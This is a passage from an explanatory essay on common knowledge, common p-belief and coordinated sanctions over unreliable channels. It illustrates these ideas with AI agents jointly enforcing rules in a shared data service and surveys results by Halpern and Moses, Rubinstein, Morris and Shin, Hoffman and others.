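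The timing of real clocks and networks is always at least slightly uncertain, and Halpern and Moses prove that no new fact can become common knowledge under such uncertainty. Strictly speaking, even the muddy children don't gain common knowledge from their father's announcement, because they may take it in at slightly different moments. The shared screen in the data service has the same problem, because it may refresh a few milliseconds earlier for one agent than for another.

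This is a problem for the four-premise argument, which concludes that decentralized enforcement fails without public signals. Under the strict standard, enforcement would fail even with public signals, because no real signal reaches everyone at exactly the same time. Yet databases and networks coordinate all the time. Halpern and Moses conclude that most joint actions need something weaker than strict common knowledge.

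### What the weaker kinds of common knowledge support

To define the weaker kinds, Halpern and Moses first describe common knowledge as a state *X* that satisfies

$$X \equiv E(\varphi \wedge X).$$

In words, the group is in state *X* exactly when everyone knows both φ and that the group is in *X*. Several states satisfy the equation, and common knowledge is the least demanding of them. Each weaker kind of common knowledge replaces *E*, "everyone knows now", with a looser condition on timing.

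| Kind | When each agent knows | Messages that can produce it | Joint sanction it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | At the same instant | Delivery takes an exactly known time | All cut agent 5 off at the same instant |
| ε-common knowledge | Within the same period of length ε | Everyone receives each message within ε of everyone else | All cut agent 5 off within ε of one another |
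| Eventual common knowledge | At some time | Every message arrives, however late | All cut agent 5 off sooner or later |
| Timestamped common knowledge | When its own clock reads *T* | Every message arrives before any clock reads *T* | Each cuts agent 5 off when its own clock reads *T* |

The timestamped kind is the closest to how engineers build systems. Suppose that messages take at most two seconds and that the agents' clocks differ by at most three. At noon on its own clock, agent 1 sends a report that proposes a cut-off at 12:00:05. The report will reach agent 2 by the time agent 2's clock shows 12:00:05, so each agent can act when its own clock shows that time, and they will act within three seconds of each other. If that is close enough to stop agent 5 from switching relays, the agents don't need to act at exactly the same time.

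None of these weaker kinds solves the problem of lost messages as long as neither agent acts when no messages get through. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals then can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will *eventually* attack. The reasoning is much as before, since the last message again makes no difference. Even if agents 1 and 2 had days to complete the cut-off, they couldn't guarantee that if one acted, the other would too.

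#### Treating silence as an alarm

The result changes if silence means that both agents *should* act. Halpern and Moses describe two processors with synchronized clocks that exchange "OK" messages at regular intervals. Each keeps sending only if it has received every "OK" so far. When the network loses a message, the intended receiver stops sending, and one interval later the other processor also knows that something went wrong. The loss becomes ε-common knowledge even though the channel is unreliable.

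Agents 1 and 2 could adapt this into an enforcement scheme. Every minute, each sends the other an "OK" if it has seen no violation and has received every "OK" due so far. Otherwise it sends nothing and cuts agent 5 off. If agent 1 sees a violation, it stops sending and cuts agent 5 off at once, and agent 2 does the same within a minute, when the next "OK" doesn't arrive. Message loss can't hide the violation from agent 2, because a lost "OK" has the same effect as one never sent. Agent 5 also gains nothing by blocking the messages, since that would get it cut off.

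Lost messages, however, lead to sanctions against an innocent agent. If the network loses 1% of messages at random, one of the two "OK"s is lost about once every 50 minutes. Sending each "OK" three times a minute, and counting it as received if any copy arrives, would reduce this to about once a year. A rival that could jam the channel could also get agent 5 cut off at any time.

This scheme shows how much the impossibility result depends on avoiding mistaken sanctions. Suppose agent 1 sees a violation by agent 5 and every message gets lost. Agent 2 can't distinguish this from a day on which agent 5 behaved well and every message got lost. If both agents sanction in the first case, agent 2 must also sanction in the second, when agent 5 is innocent. If neither sanctions in the first case, the theorem implies that they never sanction a violation that only agent 1 has seen.

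### Common knowledge tied to events

Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) argue in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that the problem with late messages lies in the usual definition of common knowledge, which requires everyone to know at the same instant. They instead tie each agent's knowledge to an event that the agent itself can observe, such as sending or receiving a message, and these events can be hours apart. Agent 5's violation is common knowledge in their sense if agent 1, when it sends the report, knows of the violation, knows that agent 2 will know of it on receiving the report, knows that agent 2 will then also know that agent 1 knew of it when sending the report, and so on without end.

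Their example is another pair of generals, who want to attack a city at sundown if conditions are right. Each needs at least an hour to prepare, and preparing for an attack that doesn't happen wastes resources. Around noon, the first general learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Under the usual definition, they don't gain common knowledge before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. Under the new one, they can have it at different times, the first general when she sends the emissary and the second when he arrives, and each can start preparing then.

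Two events *co-occur* if, in every possible course of events, either both happen, perhaps at different times, or neither does. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that sending a message makes its content common knowledge in this sense, between the sender as she sends it and the receiver as she receives it, if and only if the sending and the receiving co-occur. A carrier pigeon that takes seven or eight hours but never gets lost meets this condition.

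Gonczarowski and Moses show that the redefined concept keeps important consequences that make common knowledge useful. One is Robert Aumann's theorem that if two people start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates of something, their estimates must be the same. They also analyze a family of games like the one above, in which preparing in vain, attacking alone or attacking in bad conditions brings an infinite loss. For a wide range of ways in which the generals might learn and communicate, an equilibrium with a joint attack exists exactly when there are two events that give them the new kind of common knowledge in time to prepare. If the losses are finite, the corresponding condition uses common p-belief.

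This helps enforcement over a network that is slow but reliable. If agent 1's report is sure to reach agent 2 by midnight, agent 1 can commit to a midnight cut-off when it sends the report, and agent 2 can do so when it receives it. But if there is even a tiny chance that the report never arrives, it fails the co-occurrence condition, because agent 1 can send it without agent 2 ever receiving it. Gonczarowski and Moses accept this consequence and cite the electronic mail game, a well-known model in which messages can be lost, as a case where common knowledge is absent.

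### Coordinating with a random key

Varghese and Lynch published a solution in 1996 that works even when an opponent chooses which messages get lost, provided the agents accept a small risk that one of them will act alone. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum have now analyzed it in terms of knowledge.

The agents exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, *R*, and then each decides whether to sanction. Each starts with a 1 or a 0, which in the data service can stand for a log that does or doesn't show a violation. Their decisions must satisfy three conditions:

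- If any agent starts with 0, nobody sanctions.
- If all start with 1 and every message arrives, everybody sanctions.
- Whatever the opponent does, the probability that some sanction and others don't is at most a small number ε.

Suppose that the opponent is agent 5, which can block any message between agents 1 and 2 but can't read them. It must choose which ones to block without knowing the outcome of any random draw. The agents proceed as follows:

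1. Before its first message, agent 1 draws a random whole number from 1 to *R*, called the *key*. It includes the key in its messages.
2. In every round, each agent sends the other everything it knows.
3. Each agent keeps track of its *information level*, which starts at 0. It rises to 1 when the agent knows what the other's log shows, to 2 when it knows that the other has reached level 1, and so on.
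4. After the last round, an agent sanctions if it knows that both logs show a violation, knows the key, and has reached a level at least as high as the key.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that these levels correspond exactly to levels of knowledge about what the agents started with. An agent at level 3, for example, knows that everyone knows that everyone knows what the agents started with, but has no higher level of knowledge about it.

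The method works because the two agents' levels never differ by more than one. An agent reaches level 31 only if it knows that the other has reached level 30. Suppose there are 100 rounds, and agent 5 lets every message through for the first 30. In round 31 it blocks agent 2's message but not agent 1's, and afterward it blocks everything. Agent 2 finishes at level 31 and agent 1 at level 30. Both sanction if the key is 30 or less, and neither does if it is 32 or more. They disagree only if the key is exactly 31, which has a probability of 1 in 100. In general, the opponent can make the levels differ, but it has to guess the key, and its chance of guessing correctly is 1/*R*.

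Agent 5 can still protect itself by blocking messages. In this example, the agents sanction together with a probability of only 30%, and they never do if agent 5 blocks every message from the start. The method limits the risk that an agent sanctions alone, but it doesn't ensure that the agents sanction a violation.

#### Why no method can do better

Varghese and Lynch proved that no method can reduce the risk of disagreement below 1/(*R* + 1), which is slightly lower than the 1/*R* their own method achieves. In June 2026, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no method can do better than 1/*R*.

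The proof relies on two facts. If the agents disagree with probability at most ε, their probabilities of sanctioning differ by at most ε. And an agent must sanction with the same probability in any two situations it can't tell apart.

Suppose that both logs show a violation but no messages arrive. Each agent must allow that the other's log is clean, so both sanction with probability 0. Now suppose that only agent 2's first message arrives. Agent 2 has still received nothing, so its probability stays at 0, and agent 1's can be at most ε. If agent 1's first message arrives too, but nothing after it does, agent 1 never finds out, so its probability is still at most ε. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that agent 2's is at most ε as well. Each further round in which both messages arrive can add at most another ε. After *R* complete rounds, the agents must sanction with certainty,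 so

$$R\varepsilon \geq 1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \varepsilon \geq \frac{1}{R}.$$

Agents 1 and 2 therefore need more than 100 rounds to bring the probability of disagreement under 1%, and more than 1,000 to bring it under 0.1%. Software can exchange messages quickly, so this may be practical. At ten rounds a second, 101 rounds take about ten seconds. But halving the risk always requires doubling the number of rounds.

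An agent can also face a high risk when it has to act, even if the overall risk is low. Suppose agent 5 lets only agent 1's first message through. Agent 2 reaches level 1, while agent 1 stays at 0 and will not sanction. With 100 rounds, there is a 99% chance that the key is above 1 and neither acts. But if the key is 1, agent 2 is certain to sanction alone. An agent that recalculated its prospects at that point might refuse to sanction. The method therefore suits agents programmed to follow it better than agents that reconsider their interests at every step.

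The limit of 1/*R* also assumes an opponent that can block every message. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum consider a setting where at least one message gets through in every round and the agents know this. The lower limit on the risk is then $c \cdot 3^{-R}$ for some constant *c*. This limit shrinks by two-thirds with each round, but the result doesn't provide a method for reaching it.

### Messages lost at random

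Most networks lose messages because of congestion or faults, and nobody chooses which ones are lost. In *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* (2025), Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum studied channels that deliver each message independently with probability *p* and lose it with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. They asked how likely two agents are to disagree after *r* rounds if they use the best possible method.

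Suppose that agent 1 starts with the verdict "violation" and agent 2 with "no violation". If the network delivers at least half of the messages, the best method is for an agent to adopt the verdict "violation" as soon as it hears it. The two still disagree after a round only if agent 1's message got lost, which has probability *q*. After *r* rounds, the probability is $q^r$. If the network loses more than half of the messages, it is better for each agent to adopt whatever verdict it hears from the other. They then disagree after a round if both messages arrive, since they swap verdicts, or if neither does. The smallest achievable probability of disagreement is therefore

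$$\left(\min\{p^2+q^2,\; q\}\right)^r.$$

If 10% of messages are lost, three rounds reduce the probability to 0.1%. Even if half are lost, seven rounds bring it below 1%, whereas an intelligent opponent can make 101 rounds necessary.

The two problems also have different rules. In coordinated attack, an agent with a clean log can veto the sanction, whereas Fraigniaud and colleagues allow either outcome when the agents start with different verdicts. But the veto doesn't explain the large difference in rounds. Suppose each agent sends its log *R* times and sanctions only if its own log shows a violation and it has received at least one matching log. This respects the veto. If both logs show a violation, the agents disagree only if every copy is lost in one direction and at least one arrives in the other. This has probability $2q^R(1-q^R)$, where *q* is the chance that a message is lost. With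 10% loss and three rounds, that is about 0.2%. Halpern and Moses had already noted that this general kind of protocol is straightforward once losses are random.

Larger groups can also keep the probability of error low. *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, 2026) extends the analysis to broadcasts that reach either everyone or no one, without the sender learning which. Anyone who receives such a broadcast knows that all the other receivers have it too, so only the sender is unsure whether it arrived. For *n* agents, a two-round method that uses at most *n* broadcasts has an error probability of $q^n$. With the four enforcing agents in the data service and 10% loss, that is 1 in 10,000.

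When messages travel separately to each recipient, a large group can relay them. *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* describes a two-round method in which anyone with a violation to report tells everyone, and everyone who hears the report passes it on. If each message arrives with probability $p$, the chance that somebody in a group of $n$ misses the news is at most $n(1-p^2)^n$. With 50 agents and half of all messages lost, this is less than 1 in 30,000. However, the method lets a single report decide the matter for everyone, so a false report would spread as reliably as a true one.

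The number of messages the agents need therefore depends on who controls the channel. If agents 1 and 2 lose messages only through congestion, a few repetitions make it very unlikely that one will sanction alone. If their messages pass through agent 5's relay, agent 5 can choose which ones to drop, and repeating them doesn't help if it drops every copy. A second route that agent 5 doesn't control would then help them more than many extra rounds on the first.

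## How close to common knowledge is close enough

Agents 1 and 2 cannot make a violation common knowledge over an unreliable network. But in the two-witness game, each prefers to cut agent 5 off once it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. They therefore need only a shared state of belief that gives both this much confidence at once.

### Common p-belief

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced **common p-belief** as an approximation to common knowledge. For a fact to be common p-belief, each agent must consider it at least *p* likely, must consider it at least *p* likely that all the agents do, and so on at every further level. When *p* is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

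Nobody can check infinitely many levels of belief one by one, but Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, describes a shortcut he credits to Monderer and Samet. An event is *p-evident* if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p* whenever it happens. A fact is common *p*-belief exactly when a *p*-evident event has happened and everyone gives the fact a probability of at least *p* whenever that event happens.

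Suppose agent 1's log records a violation by agent 5. Agent 1 sends one report to agent 2 over a network that loses one message in ten, and agent 2 sends no confirmation. If the report arrives, agent 2 is certain that it arrived and agent 1 gives its arrival a probability of 0.9, so the arrival is a 0.9-evident event. Both agents then know of the violation, so the violation is common 0.9-belief.

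That is enough for a joint sanction. Suppose agent 1 cuts agent 5 off after sending the report, and agent 2 does the same after receiving it. With the payoffs of the two-witness game, agent 1 expects 3.6 from sanctioning and 2.2 from holding back. When the report arrives, agent 2 is sure agent 1 is acting, so it joins in. If no report arrives, agent 2 thinks there was probably nothing to report, and holds back. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, give the same solution for the two generals. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because agent 1 still acts alone whenever the network loses the report.

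Conversely, under any plan that both agents are willing to follow, each agent that sanctions gives a probability of at least *p* to the other sanctioning too, so the joint sanction is p-evident. If the agents sanction together only after real violations, the violation must be common p-belief whenever they do. Oyama (2015) states the general version for games with two actions in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*. This is the argument from joint action to common knowledge with *p* in place of certainty. It weakens Premise 3 to require only common belief at the agents' break-even confidence, and a single unreliable message can provide that common belief.

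### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives a famous example that seems to show the opposite. Two players have exchanged many messages about which game they are playing and still can't coordinate.

To apply it to the data service, suppose the agents' mail programs confirm every message automatically. Agent 1's program reports a violation, agent 2's program confirms the report, agent 1's program confirms the confirmation, and so on until the network loses a message. Each agent sees only how many messages its own program has sent, as in the retelling in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Suppose also that agent 5 breaks the rule one day in five, and that agent 1 never cuts agent 5 off on the other days.

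1. If agent 2 has received nothing, either there was no violation (probability 0.8) or the network lost the report (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). Agent 2 is 98% sure that there was no violation, so it holds back.
2. If agent 1 has sent a report and received no confirmation, either the report got lost or the confirmation did. When the network loses each message with probability λ, the probability that it lost the report is

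$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)\lambda}=\frac{1}{2-\lambda}.$$

With λ = 0.1, agent 1 sees a 53% chance that agent 2 has received nothing and is holding back. Agent 1 is therefore at most 47% sure that agent 2 will sanction, which is less than two-thirds, so it holds back too.

3. If agent 2 has received the report but nothing after it, the same calculation makes it 53% likely that its confirmation got lost. Agent 1 is then holding back, so agent 2 does as well.

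The argument repeats for every later message, so neither agent ever sanctions. A more reliable network doesn't help, because 1/(2 − λ) stays above one half however small λ becomes.

The two results measure closeness to common knowledge differently, so they don't conflict. Fifty delivered messages give the agents about fifty levels of knowledge. But one agent always thinks its own last message was more likely lost than delivered, and this doubt carries back through all the earlier levels. Morris and Shin show that the violation is never common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more. The single unconfirmed report creates only mutual knowledge, since agent 1 doesn't know that it arrived. It succeeds because agent 1's confidence of 0.9 is high enough and no further message can lower it.

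Confirmations are harmful here only because they have no fixed end. If agent 2 sends exactly one, it can sanction when it receives the report, since it is 90% sure that agent 1 will get the confirmation. Agent 1 sanctions if the confirmation arrives. A violation then leads to a joint sanction 81% of the time, compared with 90% without a confirmation.

Morris and Shin trace the failure to two further assumptions, that the agents cannot commit in advance and that each would rather have the other act alone than act alone itself. Agents that followed a fixed instruction to sanction on the first report would coordinate most of the time, even with endless confirmations. Agents with *p* below one half would also coordinate most of the time. If agent 5 could barely retaliate and *p* were 1/3, agent 1 would sanction without a confirmation, because 47% confidence would be enough.

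Uncertain timing can cause the same problem. Suppose again that a report is sure to arrive, either at once or after one second, but now with equal probability, and that the agents have no common clock. At every moment, each agent wants to be cutting agent 5 off only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other is doing so. If agent 2 plans to act *y* seconds after receiving the report, agent 1 waits until *y* + 1 seconds after sending it, when it can be sure. If agent 1 plans to act *x* seconds after sending, agent 2 waits until *x* seconds after receiving, because the report may have arrived at once. No *x* and *y* satisfy both *x* = *y* + 1 and *y* = *x*, so neither agent ever acts. Programs that just followed orders could act as soon as they had the news and would be at most a second apart. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the electronic mail result also holds with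 more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

### Two witnesses with unreliable detectors

In those examples, agent 1 saw the violation without error. Hoffman and colleagues study witnesses who may both be wrong and who decide without talking to each other.

Suppose the five companies also ban a tool that copies whole tables from the database. Agents 1 and 2 each have a detector that reports once a day whether agent 5 has used it. Each detector is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not there was a violation, and their errors are independent. Each agent plans to sanction agent 5 if its own detector reports a violation.

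Agent 1 has an alarm. To decide what to do, it needs to know the probability that agent 2 has one too. The table shows counts over 10,000 days for two violation rates.

| | Violations on 20% of days | Violations on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a violation | 2,000 | 200 |
| Agent 1's correct alarms | 1,900 | 190 |
| Agent 1's false alarms | 400 | 490 |
| All of agent 1's alarms | 2,300 | 680 |
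| Days when agent 2 has an alarm too | 1,825 | 205 |
| Agent 1's confidence that agent 2 has one | 0.79 | 0.30 |

If *q* is the probability of a violation and ε the error rate, the general formula, in a form that Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues, in *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, derive, is

$$\Pr(\text{agent 2 has an alarm}\mid\text{agent 1 has one})=\frac{q(1-\varepsilon)^2+(1-q)\varepsilon^2}{q(1-\varepsilon)+(1-q)\varepsilon}.$$

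Suppose violations occur on 20% of days. If agent 1's detector sounds an alarm, agent 1 is 79% confident that agent 2 has an alarm too. This exceeds its break-even confidence of 2/3, so it sanctions. If its detector is silent, it sees only a 6% chance that agent 2 has an alarm, so it holds back. The same is true of agent 2, so the plan is an equilibrium, even though neither agent has proof of a violation or knows what the other saw, and they haven't communicated.

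The plan fails if violations occur on only 2% of days, because most of agent 1's alarms are then false, and a false alarm on one detector doesn't make an alarm on the other more likely. Agent 1's confidence is then 0.30, which would be too low even if *p* were 1/3. With *p* at 2/3, the plan stops working when violations occur on fewer than about 10% of days.

When a norm makes violations rare, an alarm therefore becomes weaker evidence of a violation. Suppose agent 5 breaks the ban on 20% of days at first, and sanctions then reduce this to below 10%. Once the other agents learn of the drop, each has reason to ignore its own alarms, and agent 5 can safely return to copying tables. Agents that expect this may never keep violations far below 10% for long.

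Better detectors solve the problem, but they must be more accurate when violations are rarer. At a violation rate of 20%, the plan works with an error rate of up to about 9%. At 2%, the error rate must be just under 1% or lower. An easier remedy is for each agent to test twice and count an alarm only if both tests detect a violation. If the repeated tests make independent errors, false alarms fall from 5% to 0.25% of the days without a violation, and agent 1's confidence at the 2% rate rises from 0.30 back to 0.79. But each agent then misses almost 10% of violations instead of 5%.

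#### Five witnesses

Adding witnesses helps much less. Suppose that a larger service has five witnesses with the same detectors, that three must act for a sanction to work, and that each wants to join if at least two others will. At the 20% rate, a witness with an alarm is 83% sure that a violation occurred. If it did, at least two of the other four almost certainly have alarms. If it didn't, the chance that they do is only 1.4%. The witness's confidence that at least two others have alarms is therefore also about 83%, slightly higher than the corresponding figure with two witnesses.

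At the 2% rate, confidence is 0.29, because each witness still doubts its own alarm. More witnesses make it likely that enough of them see a real violation, but a single witness can't tell from its own detector whether one occurred. If all five had to act at the 20% rate, confidence would be 0.67, barely above the break-even point.

### Why numerical limits unravel

The ban on the copying tool is a **categorical norm**, which depends on a yes-or-no fact. The limit of 100 requests a minute is a **threshold norm**, which depends on whether a continuous quantity passes a set level. Hoffman and colleagues argue that coordinated sanctions can enforce categorical norms but usually not threshold norms, however small the errors.

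Suppose agents 1 and 2 each estimate agent 5's total traffic. Each estimate is off by up to 10 requests, with all errors in that range equally likely, and all traffic levels near the limit of 100 are about equally likely. Each agent plans to cut agent 5 off if its own estimate exceeds 100. Agent 1's estimate is 100.1. Agent 2's is about equally likely to be higher or lower than that, so agent 1 is only about 50% sure that agent 2 will cut agent 5 off. Agent 1 needs to be two-thirds sure, so it doesn't act, even though its estimate is above the limit.

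Given the probabilities in Yoeli and colleagues, agent 1 is two-thirds sure that agent 2's estimate exceeds 100 only if its own is at least about 103.7. Agent 2 reasons the same way, so the limit is in practice 103.7. But at an estimate of 103.8, agent 1 is only about 50% sure that agent 2's is above this new limit, so it won't sanction until its estimate reaches 107.3. Each further step raises the limit by about 3.7 requests, so the agents never sanction. More precise estimates would make the steps smaller but wouldn't stop them. If *p* were 1/3, the limit would fall until the agents cut agent 5 off at any level of traffic. The limit would stay at 100 only if *p* were exactly one half.

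The detectors for the copying tool never leave an agent near 50% confidence that the other agent has an alarm. An agent puts the probability at 79% if it has an alarm itself and at 6% if it doesn't.

Hoffman and colleagues also tested threshold norms in an evolutionary simulation. Strategies that earned more became more common, and a few individuals received random new thresholds to imitate experimentation. The population's average threshold drifted steadily until everyone either always sanctioned or never did.

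Some quantities fall between a yes-or-no fact and a continuous quantity because they have a limited number of levels. Hoffman and colleagues consider 10 equally likely levels, with readings that can be off by one level. A witness whose reading is just above the limit then assigns a probability of 2/3 to the other witness's reading being above it too, and a witness whose reading is just below assigns 1/3. The threshold holds if *p* lies between these values. With 20 levels and errors of up to two levels, the range shrinks to 0.4–0.6. The data service's *p* of 2/3 is at the edge of the first range and outside the second.

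An agent can't get the same benefit by rounding its own estimate, because it still knows the exact figure and will hold back when that figure is close to the limit. But designers could build relays that report only "over" or "under", not the count. An agent that reads "over" would then average across all the traffic levels that could have produced that reading, most of which may be far from the limit.

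#### Limits that do hold

Threshold norms survive when an agent can impose the sanction alone, such as by refusing to buy relay services from any company whose traffic it estimates at over 100. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which sues companies whose pollution exceeds a set level and doesn't need other enforcers to join in.

It also helps if sanctioning a worse violation brings a larger benefit in itself. If this effect is strong enough, it can support one threshold even when the agents have to coordinate. But the payoffs determine where that threshold lies, and it may not be where the group wants it. A threshold can also form when some levels of harm are much more likely than others, but it too may not be where the group wants it, and in the simulations it was unstable.

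Advance commitment removes the problem. If the companies install a program that refuses agent 5's requests at any estimate above 100, and the agents can't override it, no agent can hesitate at 100.1. A number that everyone can see also works. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that Harvard students could have a norm of wearing flip-flops only when the public thermometer over Harvard Square reads 95 degrees or more. A shared traffic display would work the same way for the data service, even if it were slightly inaccurate.

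A related difficulty arises when penalties vary in size. Morris and Shin consider two people who each choose a point on a street and want to choose the same one. In the data service, suppose agents 1 and 2 must each choose how many hours to block agent 5, and each wants only to match the other. They would like to block it for 20 hours after a serious violation and 10 after a mild one, and the two kinds are equally common. Agent 1 always recognizes the kind, but agent 2 gets it wrong 5% of the time. After a serious violation, agent 1 expects agent 2 to choose 20 hours with probability 0.95 and 10 with probability 0.05, so agent 1's best choice is 19.5 hours. After a mild one, it is 10.5. The gap between the two penalties has shrunk from 10 hours to 9. Agent 2 then adjusts to agent 1, which reduces the gap to 8.1, and the gap keeps shrinking with each further adjustment. In every equilibrium,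 both agents impose the same penalty for both kinds of violation.

#### Another explanation for rigid rules

Rules without gradations may exist for reasons other than coordination. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) propose that such rules prevent false excuses. In their model, people sometimes have a good reason not to contribute to a common project, such as illness, but others can't reliably tell a real reason from an invented one. A flexible norm excuses anyone who seems to have a good reason, while a rigid norm excuses nobody. The flexible norm wastes less effort, but it tempts people to invent excuses when they would otherwise contribute, so the rigid norm can survive in groups where trust is lower.

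In this model, each person decides alone whom to trust, so the model predicts rigid rules even where sanctions need no coordination. Hoffman and colleagues expect limits and gradations to reappear in those cases. The two explanations also concern different features of a rule. Lie-Panis and colleagues count speed limits as rigid rules, but speed limits are also threshold norms. Similarly, if agent 5 could not escape a sanction by claiming an emergency, the limit of 100 requests would be rigid, but it could still unravel because the other agents' estimates differ.

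### When all witnesses make the same mistake

The calculations so far assume that witnesses err independently. If they make the same errors, they agree more easily but are more often wrong together.

If agents 1 and 2 use the same detector output, either both have an alarm or neither does. An agent with an alarm is then certain that the other has one, so joint sanctions work at any rate of violation. But nothing filters out false alarms. The table shows what share of joint alarms would be false at the same 5% error rate as before.

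| Violation rate | Detectors | Confidence that the other agent has an alarm | Share of joint alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Independent errors | 0.79 | 1% |
| 20% | Identical errors | 1 | 17% |
| 2% | Independent errors | 0.30 | 12% |
| 2% | Identical errors | 1 | 72% |

In the last case, almost three-quarters of the joint sanctions would punish an innocent agent. Partial overlap can be nearly as bad. Suppose that violations occur on 2% of days, and that agent 2's detector sometimes repeats agent 1's reading and otherwise works independently. The agents are confident enough to sanction only if the detector repeats the reading at least about 52% of the time, and at that rate 59% of their joint alarms are false.

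Agents that run the same AI model can correctly predict each other's verdicts and still be wrong about a violation. If agents 1 and 2 give the same log to copies of one model and ask whether agent 5 broke the rule, they may well get the same wrong answer. If they read different logs, their mistakes overlap only in part, because the copies tend to interpret evidence the same way but each log has its own gaps and errors. Either way, a platform that waits for three reports before it removes an agent gets less protection if all three come from copies of one model than if they are independent. An attacker that finds a way to make one copy misread innocent traffic could also mislead the rest.

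If the companies used different models or different kinds of detector, agreement between their agents would be better evidence of guilt. But agreement would also be harder to reach, and the agents might stop sanctioning when violations are rare. More accurate detectors improve both agreement and accuracy, whereas shared errors improve only agreement. Partly shared errors also don't solve the problem with threshold norms, because each agent's estimate still has some error of its own. An agent whose estimate is at the limit therefore can't tell which side of it the other agent's estimate is on.

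### Evidence from people

Beliefs about other people's beliefs can also keep sanctions going after everyone has stopped supporting the rule. Wahhaj (2012), in *Social Norms, Higher-Order Beliefs and the Emperor's New Clothes*, illustrates this with Andersen's story, in which swindlers claim their cloth is invisible to anyone stupid or unfit for office. A minister who thinks others believe this keeps quiet about seeing nothing. A second minister may know nobody believes it, but if he thinks everyone else is like the first minister, he keeps quiet too. The same reasoning can continue to any finite level. In Wahhaj's model, people shun those who break a taboo even though nobody holds it, nobody thinks others hold it, and so on for many levels, as long as belief in the taboo survives at some higher level.

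AI agents that penalize one another for failing to enforce could get stuck in the same way. If the companies abolish the 100-request limit and tell each agent separately, an agent may go on refusing violators' requests because it isn't sure that the others have heard, or that they know it has heard. Announcing the change to all the agents together would end this, much as the pretence in the story ends when a child says in public that the emperor is naked.

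*Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior* (Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested whether such beliefs affect what people do, with 5,201 women in 150 villages in Kyrgyzstan. In a representative sample of the women, 92% wanted women to be more active in politics. Support looked weaker at each further level of belief. On average, participants guessed that 69% of women wanted this, and that their neighbors would guess 61%.

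The researchers gave each woman one of two real expert estimates, that either 1 in 10 or 7 in 10 people supported women's participation. They told about half of each group that many of their neighbors had received the same information. A few days later they recorded who came to a village meeting about community grants, where neighbors could see who attended.

The estimate alone changed what women believed about others' opinions but had no clear effect on attendance. When women also heard that their neighbors knew the estimate, the difference in attendance between the high and low estimates shifted by 3 percentage points in the expected direction. That evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten (p = 0.098). The evidence is stronger for women who received the low estimate. Hearing that their neighbors had received it too reduced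 their attendance by 3.6 points, from about 19% (p = 0.006). Attendance did not change significantly among women who received the high estimate, and the overall effect did not last into the following months.

Expected punishment may explain the drop. Ten to twelve months later, the researchers asked 3,760 women to imagine seeing others attend such a meeting. Among women told to imagine that they opposed political activity by women, the share who said they would punish the attendees was 1.1 percentage points higher if the other villagers opposed it too, rising from below 0.5% to about 1.5%. This fits the two-witness game, in which an agent that wants to sanction waits until it expects support. But very few women said they would punish in either case, and they were describing what they would do in an imaginary village. When the researchers asked what form punishment would take, the most common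 answer was scolding the person in public, which one villager can do alone.

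## Repeated dealings with public and with private signals

So far, agents 1 and 2 have decided only once whether to sanction agent 5. Agents that deal with each other every day can also enforce a norm by making their conduct tomorrow depend on what they observe today. The *folk theorems*, a family of results in game theory, show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs that the game makes possible, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The first versions assumed that everyone sees exactly what everyone else did. Later versions allow noisy signals, first public and then private.

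### A noisy signal that both agents see

Suppose agents 1 and 2 depend on each other's relays, and the norm between them is to carry the other's requests at full speed. Each can secretly break the norm by *throttling*, or giving the other's requests low priority. An agent that carries loses capacity worth 40 points a day, and the other gains 140 points. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each agent does better today by throttling, whatever the other does, but both prefer that both carry than that both throttle.

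| Agent 1's choice, agent 2's choice | Agent 1's points | Agent 2's points |
|---|---|---|
| Carry, carry | 100 | 100 |
| Carry, throttle | −40 | 140 |
| Throttle, carry | 140 | −40 |
| Throttle, throttle | 0 | 0 |

Each agent values tomorrow's points at 90% of today's. A public status board tests both relays daily and lists each as "fast" or "slow". Each reading is wrong 10% of the time, and the errors are independent.

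The agents can start by carrying, then carry each day if the previous day's two readings matched and throttle if they differed. When both carry, the readings differ with probability 18%. If only agent 1 throttles, this rises by 64 percentage points to 82%. Each agent loses 100 points from a day of mutual throttling, equivalent to losing 90 points a day earlier. By throttling today, agent 1 would gain 40 points but lose 0.64 × 90 = 57.6 on average, so it carries.

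The rule also restores cooperation. After a day when both agents throttle, the board most likely lists both relays as slow, so the readings match and both agents carry again. An agent that tried to end the punishment early by carrying alone would lose 40 points and probably prolong it.

Under this rule nobody ever breaks the norm first, so every punishment starts with a false reading and falls on innocent agents. Both agents know this but still punish, because each knows the other has read the same board and is about to throttle. If they forgave false readings, throttling would bring no penalty. In the long run they carry on 82% of days and spend the other 18% punishing each other because of false readings.

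Similarly, in Green and Porter's 1984 model of a cartel, the firms can't see how much the others produce, but they all see the market price. A low price may mean that one firm has overproduced or that demand has fallen. In both cases, the firms start a price war and later return to the cartel together.

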